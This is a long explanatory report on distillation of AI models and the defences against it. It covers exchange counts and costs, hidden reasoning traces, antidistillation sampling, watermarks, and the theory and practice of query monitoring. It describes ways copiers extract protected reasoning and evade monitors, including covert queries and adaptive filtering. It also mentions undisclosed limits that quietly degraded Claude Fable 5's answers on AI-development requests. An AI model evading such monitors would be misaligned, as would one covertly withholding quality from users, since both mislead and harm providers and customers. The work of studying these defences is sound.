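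Chinese officials had taken a less sweeping position in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### What an exchange count measures

The number of exchanges measures how often a company used a model, not how much its own model improved as a result. The totals also combine different kinds of use. Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, which served those customers whether or not Moonshot later trained on the exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Zhipu used most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted during one ten-day period to clean text it had already collected.

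Collecting more outputs does not always produce a larger gain. In the controlled experiments, a thousand well-chosen reasoning traces were enough to improve one student model sharply, so a few thousand solutions to problems that a student can almost solve might help a copier more than millions of routine answers.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It did not publish figures for either finding, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were or whether they would apply to a student as strong as a recent Qwen or Kimi model.

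A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the American models' answers and one without, and compare them. The accused companies could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the result.

### What would the answers cost?

Anthropic's February count for MiniMax was 13 million exchanges. Assuming an average of 2,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million output tokens, those answers would cost $390,000. These figures illustrate why buying answers can be attractive.

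13,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $390,000

This comes to three cents per exchange. NSA, CISA and FBI quote DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, from its V3 report, which is about 14 times that total. At three cents each, even the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would cost about $4.5 million. Wildeford and Bearman cite data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

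These comparisons leave out several things:

- **Longer exchanges.** An agent working on a software task may read and write far more than 2,000 tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the same calculation gives $2.0 million to $4.9 million. Some of those tokens would be input, which providers usually sell at a lower price, but the first calculation ignored the cost of input altogether.
- **Discounts and fraud.** The agencies say the companies saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Anthropic says resellers used stolen payment cards and credentials. The companies may therefore have paid much less than the list price.
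- **The rest of the student's training.** The $390,000 pays only for answers. The copier also needs a capable base model, computing power to train it further, and staff to write prompts and discard bad answers. Some attempts will fail.
- **The rest of DeepSeek's costs.** The $5.6 million covers the computing for V3's official training, but not the earlier research and experiments. The agencies call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of data that they say DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

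The two sums therefore pay for different things, and a company that spent $390,000 on answers would not own a copy of Claude. But that price is unlikely to stop a large company from collecting the answers.

### How much did distillation contribute?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

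Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, also doubts that distillation has been decisive. Responding to Anthropic's February report in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training, since Olmo 3's set of example answers for those stages had about 20 billion tokens. Even so, he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies achieve at those stages.

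Lambert gives two main reasons. First, adding another model's answers to a training set sometimes makes the student model worse, so a company has to do real research to benefit from them. Second, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

Later reports weaken part of this argument. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks in July 2026 as Lambert considered negligible, although some may only have served customers. A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning without supplying the student's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Xiaomi had Claude rebuild the software environments from its users' sessions. But the argument that the student needs a great deal of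 its own computing still holds.

Advocates of stronger measures also admit that the effect is uncertain. Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions against the companies, yet describe how much capability distillation transfers as "unclear and disputed". tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation has a "plausibly significant influence" on Chinese models. They list it with smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers returning from the United States. China's own chips, researchers and data contribute too. All of these can improve the same model, so no one can tell from the gap between Chinese and American models how much any one of them contributed.

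Companies can also keep up by using published research. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little computing power find new methods faster than those with a lot, and considers whether the smaller developers replicate others' innovations instead. A company that repeats a published training method doesn't need the original model's answers.

Open models make it even harder to identify the source of an ability. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distill without using Claude or GPT. Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* how prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models, though those models' owners had released the weights for others to use.

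Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that relying on distillation may harm China, according to *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026). The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers cautioned that developers could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. But according to the analysis newsletter Interconnected, not every Chinese developer needs distillation, and losing access to American models would be "a temporary setback for some labs". Independent developers would suffer most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

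## Can answers be withheld or altered so that they teach less?

Providers can make their answers less useful as training data, but most ways of doing this also make the answers less useful to customers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a copier may want for training a model. Leaving out steps makes it less useful to both. Providers often can't tell from a request's wording what the answer is for. Anthropic published an example prompt similar to ones it had seen copiers send in huge numbers. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning", which many paying customers also want.

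### Hiding the reasoning

The mildest measures withhold outputs that few customers use, such as the logits that OpenAI and Google restricted after the attack on the last layer. But copiers can train on text alone, so providers of reasoning models also hide the reasoning trace. The customer sees the final answer, often with a short summary of the reasoning.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measures how much this hampers a copier. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher because its traces are public, and had another model summarise them. The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

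| Training material | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Reconstructed traces and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training directly on the answers and summaries made Qwen less accurate and improved Llama by only a few points. A separate model, trained on the reasoning of a model much weaker than R1, produced the reconstructed traces. These only had to give the student a plausible route to R1's answer, not match R1's real reasoning. On JEEBench, training on them closed more than half of the accuracy gap between summaries and full traces for Qwen, and all of it for Llama.

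The results for a commercial teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, are harder to interpret. Its answers to 10,000 questions cost $173. When the copier had only the weak model to help with reconstruction, Qwen reached 73.2% on MATH-500 and 31.6% on JEEBench, two to three points better than without training. With R1's help, the scores rose to 76.0% and 43.7%, but R1's public traces alone gave 72.2% and 43.7%. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally strong, and expect reconstruction to help most when the hidden model is much stronger than any model the copier already has.

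Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested a harsher measure that removes the working from answers, so that a customer with a mathematics problem receives only the final result, such as "42". A Qwen student trained on these answers scored 31.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for a student trained on the full ones. Its programming did not suffer, because a program shows its own method. However, the same Qwen model scored 71.2% before any such training in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the two sets of tests are comparable, even the full answers taught Jiang's student no mathematics, and the low score shows only that bare answers can damage a student. A copier would notice the damage and go back to the original model.

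Copiers can also continue training the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to solve them on the first attempt. Approximate traces can be enough, because at first the student needs to succeed only occasionally. In one experiment, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters did worse after training on reconstructed traces than on full ones, but reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap on the harder tests. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, but the experiments covered only mathematics and small students.

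OpenAI found that full traces kept an advantage over summaries in cybersecurity. In November 2026, its *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact traces on cybersecurity grounds. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained one base model on full traces and, separately, on summaries with final answers, and the version trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that the comparison included a small amount of reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the results in mathematics. OpenAI's student models apparently learned from the summaries without any attempt to reconstruct the full traces, and security work may depend more on details that a summary leaves out.

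Hiding a model's reasoning trace helps only if others can't extract it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had extracted protected reasoning from the company's models without breaking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

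O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates cover only the attacks OpenAI tried. If the lower rate held over a million attempts, the copier would still have 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their student model.

### Adding noise to a classifier's answers

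A provider can also distort its answers. The theory is clearest for classifiers. Suppose a loan service gives the wrong decision with probability η, and chance decides afresh for every query. A copier can send the same application m times and take the majority decision, which is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m(1/2 − η)²). To get all of q applications right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to send each one

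m = ln(q/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²)

times. With 5% errors, a million applications and δ = 1%, m is 46. For a billion applications it is 63. In 2020 Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in this way that independent noise raises the number of queries only by a logarithmic factor.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the service always makes the same mistake on the same application. But the mistakes then act like ordinary errors in training data. By the formula from the earlier loan example, even a 30% error rate raises the number of examples needed only about sixfold. A provider would have to give honest applicants many wrong decisions to make copying much harder.

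A service that returns probabilities can distort them without changing the top label. Copiers who know how the distortion works can try to estimate the original probabilities. ModelGuard, a defence that Minxue Tang and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to counter these adaptive copiers. It distorts the probabilities to reveal as little information as possible about the originals, while keeping the returned values within a fixed distance of them. A copier who cares only about task accuracy may still do well enough with the labels.

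### Choosing words that teach badly

Simple changes to a language model's answers do little to stop a student model from learning from them. Jiang had another model paraphrase the teacher's answers, and at the strongest setting the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500, slightly higher than with the original wording. Jiang also replaced up to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics and programming hardly changed. A provider using this defence would give its customers wrong answers almost a third of the time. The student in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment also learned from many wrong solutions.

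Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, looked for changes to answers that would harm students more than customers. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model as a proxy for the student.

1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning problems and calculates the direction in which a change of weights would raise this loss fastest.
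2. It makes two copies of the proxy. One has moved a small distance ε in that direction and reasons slightly worse. The other has moved the same distance the opposite way and reasons slightly better.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every candidate. It then makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that the worse copy prefers.

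The teacher samples each token with probability proportional to

exp( log p(token)/τ + λΔ(token) ),

where p is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities given by the worse and the better copy, the added term is

Δ(token) = ( log p₊(token) − log p₋(token) ) / 2ε.

This term estimates how much a small training step on the token would raise the proxy's loss. Such a step moves the proxy's weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. If moving towards the worse copy also makes the token more likely, the two directions partly align, so training on the token should make the proxy reason worse. Both effects depend on the same dot product of two gradients, so the provider can score the whole vocabulary by running two copies of the proxy, without trying a training step for every possible token.

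Suppose that, at temperature 1, the teacher's next word is "so" with probability 60% or "thus" with probability 40%. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus", the probabilities become 35.6% and 64.4%. Both words fit, so the reader loses nothing. With a larger λ, however, the teacher will sometimes produce a word that causes mistakes in its own reasoning.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary traces scored up to 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student's score fell to as little as 40%. When they instead raised the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy, the student still scored about 52%. In another test, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's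 from 65% to 56%.

Stronger settings make the teacher's answers less accurate for customers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that when the teacher had lost about 20% of its accuracy, the student did worse than it would have without distillation. The method also needs about twice as much computing per token if the proxy is half the teacher's size, though a smaller proxy would reduce that.

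The estimate covers a single small step from the proxy's weights. A real student starts from other weights and takes thousands of steps, so the defence relies on the harm carrying over, as it did from the Qwen proxy to the Llama student. Savani and colleagues compare their method to a stream cipher because the distortion changes with every token. But the traces must stay readable and mostly correct, and no hardness assumption prevents a student from learning from them.

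Later methods change whole traces while trying to keep them useful to readers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on its rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, no better than guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets "thought anchors", the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and tries to keep the text coherent, which makes the defence harder for a copier to notice. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) changes the form of a trace but keeps its information. It points out that self-talk tells a reader little, yet a student model assigns it low probabilities. The method weakened students with up to 32 billion parameters.

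### When the copier adapts

In most of these tests, the copier trains on every answer as it arrives. *The Distillation Game* argues that a realistic copier may filter the answers or give some of them more weight. On GSM8K and MATH, students that adapted in this way recovered substantially more capability than the usual tests had suggested. Defences that need a lot of computation also lost much of their apparent advantage over one that needs little, which combines the teacher with a proxy student while generating each answer.

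Some distortions survive a crude attempt to remove them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style and structure of the traces, then paraphrases them with DIPPER, an older model, to try to remove the changes. Students trained on the paraphrased traces still did poorly on GSM8K. A determined copier would use a much more capable model to rewrite the traces.

Reinforcement learning is another way around the defence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those taught at the two lower strengths were almost as good as a student of the undefended teacher and better than a student that had skipped distillation. The harm lasted only at the highest strength, when the teacher had become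 very bad. Even a 10% loss would probably be more than a provider could accept in a product. The models were tiny, though, with 1.5 billion parameters in the teacher and 0.5 billion in the student.

A related defence failed against *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies a model's ability to judge other models' answers. The defender retrained the last layer of the judging model to push its probabilities away from those of a proxy student. For one Qwen model, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.007 on three types of judging. None of these defences has yet been publicly tested as extensively as AES.

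### Marking the answers

A provider that can't stop copying may still be able to recognise a copy. The last-layer signatures described earlier do not carry over to a student, but a watermark is a pattern in the text itself, so a student trained on that text may learn it.

In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two groups before each token, and the model slightly favours one of them. If the groups are equally large, about 5,000 of 10,000 tokens of unmarked text should come from the favoured groups, with a standard deviation of 50. A suspected copy that produces 5,300 is six standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests. Like a cipher's designer, the provider has a random key, and can use it to work out the rate of false alarms as long as the tokens are close to independent.

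No such calculation exists for how many copies the test would miss. Patterns of this kind often disappear when someone rephrases the text, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a watermark survives when a copier reconstructs the traces and trains a student on them. They also stress that a watermark can help show where a model came from but does not prevent copying.

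Even a clear positive result would show only that the student had learned from marked text, not how its developer had obtained that text. The text could have come from web pages that contain the model's answers, like those in DeepSeek's training data. A provider could trace the text to an account by giving each customer a different watermark key, but it would then have to test many more keys against each suspected model.

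### What honest customers lose

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to supervise. O’Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone who sees that an agent has stopped following instructions may be able to stop it before it deletes something. Summaries, though, can keep passwords and other secrets in the trace from reaching the output. But if copiers can reconstruct useful reasoning, honest customers lose much more detail than copiers do.

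Competition also limits what a provider can do. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* predicts that customers will choose a better model over a better-protected one. It argues that restrictions are more promising on particular subjects, where an answer could do harm as well as help a copier. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity requests, for example, reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Much of the burden of such safeguards falls on security researchers with legitimate questions.

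In June 2026, a dispute arose over undisclosed limits in Claude Fable 5. The limits applied to requests about AI development, while the model's response to distillation attempts was visible. A customer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a worse answer may trust it or underestimate the model's capability. Antidistillation sampling carries the same risk for every customer because it makes some answers worse without any visible sign. If a provider disclosed which answers it had altered, copiers would know which ones to discard.

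## Can copying be recognised from the queries?

Providers can often recognise large copying campaigns, because these leave traces in accounts, payments and timing as well as in the queries. The queries alone are weaker evidence. For some simple kinds of model, theorists have proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method of monitoring queries can stop every copier without also blocking honest customers.

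### A guarantee based on watching queries

A query monitor examines the inputs each customer sends and refuses service if they look like an attempt to copy the model. It doesn't change the model's answers. Some attacks should be easy to spot this way. For example, finding a neuron's kinks takes many nearly identical inputs, which few honest customers would send.

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer describes a wide range of such monitors in one abstract form, the observational defence. It judges customers by the distribution of their queries and has two goals:

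- **Completeness.** Honest customers can use the model freely.
- **Soundness.** The defence catches copiers and prevents them from reconstructing the model.

Either goal is trivial without the other, since a monitor could admit everyone or refuse everyone. A defence that met both could give the provider provable security. Suppose the honest customers of a loan service send applications that follow some known distribution. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

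1. The monitor serves customers whose queries look like random draws from that distribution and refuses all others.
2. A copier who wants answers must therefore send queries that look like an honest customer's.
3. The copier then receives inputs and answers that look like random examples.
4. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from random examples, the copier cannot build a copy.

Step 4 has to assume that models are hard to learn from random examples. This must hold for typical commercial models, because a few very hard cases would not protect the others. A monitor's value therefore depends on how hard the model already is to learn.

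| Learning from random examples | Learning from chosen queries | What a query monitor can add |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | No guarantee, because a copier can ask what honest customers ask |
| Hard | Easy | Possibly a guarantee, if copiers have to ask ordinary questions |
| Hard | Hard | Nothing essential, because the model is already hard to copy |

Many useful abilities probably belong in the first row, because companies train models on examples and ordinary customers' questions can supply similar examples. A network built from a pseudorandom function belongs in the last row. Decision trees appear to belong in the middle row, because the best methods known for learning them are much faster with chosen queries.

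### Queries that only look ordinary

The argument fails at step 3. Because the copier knows how it chose its queries, it can learn more from the answers than it would from random examples, even when the queries look random to the monitor.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, studied this possibility with a different problem in mind. They imagine a biologist who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein, in a laboratory where anyone can watch her experiments. They ask whether she can design experiments that teach her the answer and teach the onlookers nothing useful. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

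- **Learning.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's hypothesis has an error within ε of the best one in the class it is considering.
- **Privacy.** Someone who has only random examples could efficiently produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

An observer therefore gains no more than a supply of random examples. As far as Canetti and Karchmer knew, every earlier algorithm that learned from chosen queries let an observer learn the function too. Their privacy condition holds even if the observer has other information about the function, which matters here because a provider observing the queries has the whole model.

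Their algorithms rely on Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of finding a parity function's secret set of positions from random examples, some of which have wrong answers. No efficient way to solve it is known. LPN samples look random to anyone without the secret, so a learner can use them to disguise its queries.

Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible in the following cases.

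| What the learner can find | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A secret parity function on n bits, where each position belongs to the secret set with probability 1/√n and each answer is wrong with probability 1/√n | Low-noise LPN is hard |
| The large Fourier coefficients, up to degree O(log n), of any function from n bits to one bit | Standard LPN is subexponentially hard |
| A hypothesis that approximates any such function almost as well as the best decision tree of size poly(n) | Standard LPN is subexponentially hard |

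With n = 10,000, the secret set in the first row has about 100 positions, and 1% of the answers are wrong. A Fourier coefficient measures how closely a function follows the parity of a particular set of input positions, and its degree is the size of that set. If the function and the parity agree on 90% of inputs, the coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. "Subexponentially hard" is a stronger assumption than usual because it also rules out certain algorithms whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than exponentially.

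The proof is a reduction. Suppose honest customers send uniformly random strings of bits, and a monitor admits 99% of them but only 50% of covert learners. Anyone could then use the monitor to recognise LPN samples:

1. Take a batch of data that consists either of LPN samples or of truly random bits.
2. Use the batch to disguise a set of queries, and give these to the monitor.
3. If the batch came from LPN, the queries look exactly like a covert learner's, and the monitor admits them half the time. If it was truly random, they look exactly like an honest customer's, and the monitor admits them 99% of the time.
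4. Repeat with fresh batches from the same source until the rate of admission is clear.

If LPN is hard, any efficient monitor that admits 99% of honest customers must also admit almost exactly 99% of covert learners.

Karchmer turned this into a limit on observational defences. If standard LPN is subexponentially hard, then for any model that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient observational defence can be both sound and complete, even in a basic sense of completeness. The attack in the proof treats the defence as a black box and does not adapt to it, so replacing one efficient monitor with another would not help. Cryptographers normally use hardness assumptions to protect the party with a secret from attackers, but here the attacker has the secret and the assumption protects them from the monitor.

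Canetti and Karchmer also considered an observer who changes the answers. A learner that already has some genuine random examples can either detect harmful changes and stop or learn a good hypothesis anyway. This holds for the low-degree Fourier coefficients and the decision trees in the table, under the same assumption. Like the monitor, a provider trying to secretly give suspected copiers worse answers could not tell which queries to answer badly. The provider could still make the learner give up by altering everyone's answers, but honest customers would get those answers too.

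### Does this apply to language models?

These theorems concern functions of bits, and most assume that honest customers choose every bit by an independent coin toss. Karchmer extended the method to other distributions with independent inputs, but only for functions that depend on a logarithmic number of inputs, about ten out of a thousand. Words in a sentence depend heavily on one another, so neither version covers ordinary text.

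Later research has extended covert learning to other settings, such as learning from quantum data in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025). No published theorem seems to settle whether an efficient monitor could recognise every attempt to copy a language model. The results for decision trees mean that a provider cannot assume such a monitor must exist, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

Someone copying a language model may not need covert learning, because they can often send the same requests as an honest customer.

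### What providers watch in practice

Karchmer's limit applies only to defences based on queries. A provider also knows who opened each account, how the customer paid and when the requests arrived. Copiers who need millions of answers have to leave some record of this kind.

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure shows why these records matter. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily send. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts stood out as a group because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also looks for tens of thousands of variations of a prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts and all targeting one narrow ability.

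Anthropic says it has built classifiers for suspicious requests, along with tools that recognise patterns of behaviour and link accounts acting together. It says it has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. But one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with other customers' requests, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

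Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, since each of them may see only part of a campaign. Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, give some theoretical support for this. They study a learner that sends queries to several servers, all of which compute the same function. For functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, they prove that the learner can query in such a way that the combined records of all but one of the servers are no more informative than random examples. Their guarantee does not cover an observer who has the records of every server. The closest practical case is a model that a company sells through several cloud platforms, although here too the theorem covers only much simpler functions.

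*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes a copier by how many queries it can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. The paper treats the copier's own computing, including training the student, as free. In this description, quotas, bans and the monitoring of coordinated accounts act mainly by reducing the number of queries. They do not make any single answer less useful for training, so a provider has to say how many queries a copier could still make before anyone can judge whether the defence works.

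### Anthropic's results in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most specific public figures. The company says "early evidence" suggests that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens copiers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

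A Chinese news account by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defence:

- **Restricted access to reasoning.** With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the history of a conversation with Claude. Older models cannot read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
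- **A classifier in two stages.** It looks for attempts to extract protected reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says it raises a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time.
- **Costs for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits on use. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

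Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company considers the system about as robust as its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Unlike a cipher's security definition, this comparison does not specify the copier's resources.

The classifier has an easier task than Karchmer's monitor. It looks for requests that try to obtain reasoning Anthropic hides, and such requests may be recognisable from their content. Someone who copies the model by training on its ordinary visible answers doesn't need to send such requests, so the October figures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic can detect that kind of copying.

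The figures are also Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them. They include only extraction that the company recognised, so they may miss copying by accounts it has not identified. Anthropic published a false-alarm rate but no comparable rate for missed attempts.

Most importantly, the headline figure, like the earlier exchange counts, measures data taken, not capability lost. A copier who chose the remaining traces carefully might lose very little capability.

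Anthropic reports one experiment on capability. According to 许, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This suggests that protecting the exact reasoning has some benefit. But the experiment compares full traces with summaries, so it doesn't measure how much the October defences weakened any real copier. The account also omits the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

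Anthropic acknowledges that the restriction on editing conversations forces some developers to change their software, and that the classifier blocks a small number of legitimate requests, which customers still have to pay for. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing copiers' requests for trillions of tokens. It adds that copiers are paying customers and defences are expensive, so companies have a financial incentive to do nothing. If other providers do nothing, copiers can move to their less protected models.

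### What a false-positive rate of 0.1% means

A false-positive rate is the share of honest requests that a detector flags by mistake. The provider cannot work out from this rate alone how likely a flagged request is to be honest, because that also depends on how common copying is.

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, and its detector flags 0.1% of honest requests and 90% of copiers' requests. The traffic figure and the 90% are illustrative assumptions.

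| Share of requests from copiers | Copiers' requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 999,900 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, yet most of its flags are correct in the first row and wrong in the last. In each row, it blocks about a million requests a day from honest customers. A single blocked request may be only a nuisance, but a provider that banned accounts after one flag would ban a great many honest customers.

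Combining flags helps considerably. An honest account that sends 700 requests would receive 0.7 false flags on average, while a copier's account with the same traffic would receive about 630. If errors were independent, a rule that banned accounts with ten or more flags would catch the copier and ban only about four in a billion honest accounts of that size. The limit would have to depend on volume, though, because an honest company with 10,000 requests would receive ten false flags on average and would be banned more than half the time.

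In practice, the detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. A company whose normal work resembles copying may trigger the detector again and again, so repeated flags add little evidence. Automated tests, for example, can resemble copying because they send the same prompts many times and often concentrate on one task.

KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an anonymous writer on the forum Hacker News said Anthropic had accused the writer's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models, and its automated tests might have caused the suspicion. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message or any other evidence, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. Although the story may be false, the difficulty is real. A customer can show what its tests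 do but can hardly prove that it has never trained a model on the answers.

### Making each query cost more

A provider can also make copying take more computation without accusing anyone. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes requiring the customer's computer to do some work for each answer. In a typical proof-of-work puzzle, the computer searches for a number that, when combined with the request and put through a fixed scrambling function, gives a result beginning with b zeros in binary. The search takes about 2^b attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution with a single attempt.

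"Calibrated" means that the puzzle's difficulty depends on the query. Without calibration, a puzzle hard enough to deter a large company would be intolerable for everyone else. If an hour on one processor core is assumed to cost five cents, adding three cents to the cost of a query would require 36 minutes of work. That would only double the three cents per exchange assumed earlier for MiniMax's campaign, but an ordinary customer would have to wait 36 minutes or rent more processors.

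A provider using calibration would give easy puzzles to customers with ordinary queries and hard ones to customers whose queries seem to reveal more about the model. To do this, it would have to tell these customers apart, which is the same problem as in monitoring. Wherever covert learning works, any efficient rule for setting the difficulty would give a copier almost exactly the same puzzles as an honest customer.

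## What can API-only access protect?

A provider that offers its model only through an API protects the exact weights, because nobody knows how to recover a large model's weights from its answers. The provider also keeps control of its own copy and can delay its rivals. But it can't count on remaining the only company with the model's abilities.

### Lending the tool without the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers of risky models should let people use them without releasing the model files, which can be copied. A partial release doesn't work well. When Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT, they left out the code that produces its text, because its replies were often offensive. Users without that code couldn't use the chatbot, while anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything.

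Shevlane distinguishes two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. OpenAI, for example, allowed keyword extraction with GPT-3, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane lists training a new model on the original's outputs as one way to reproduce a model, and suggests limiting the number of queries.

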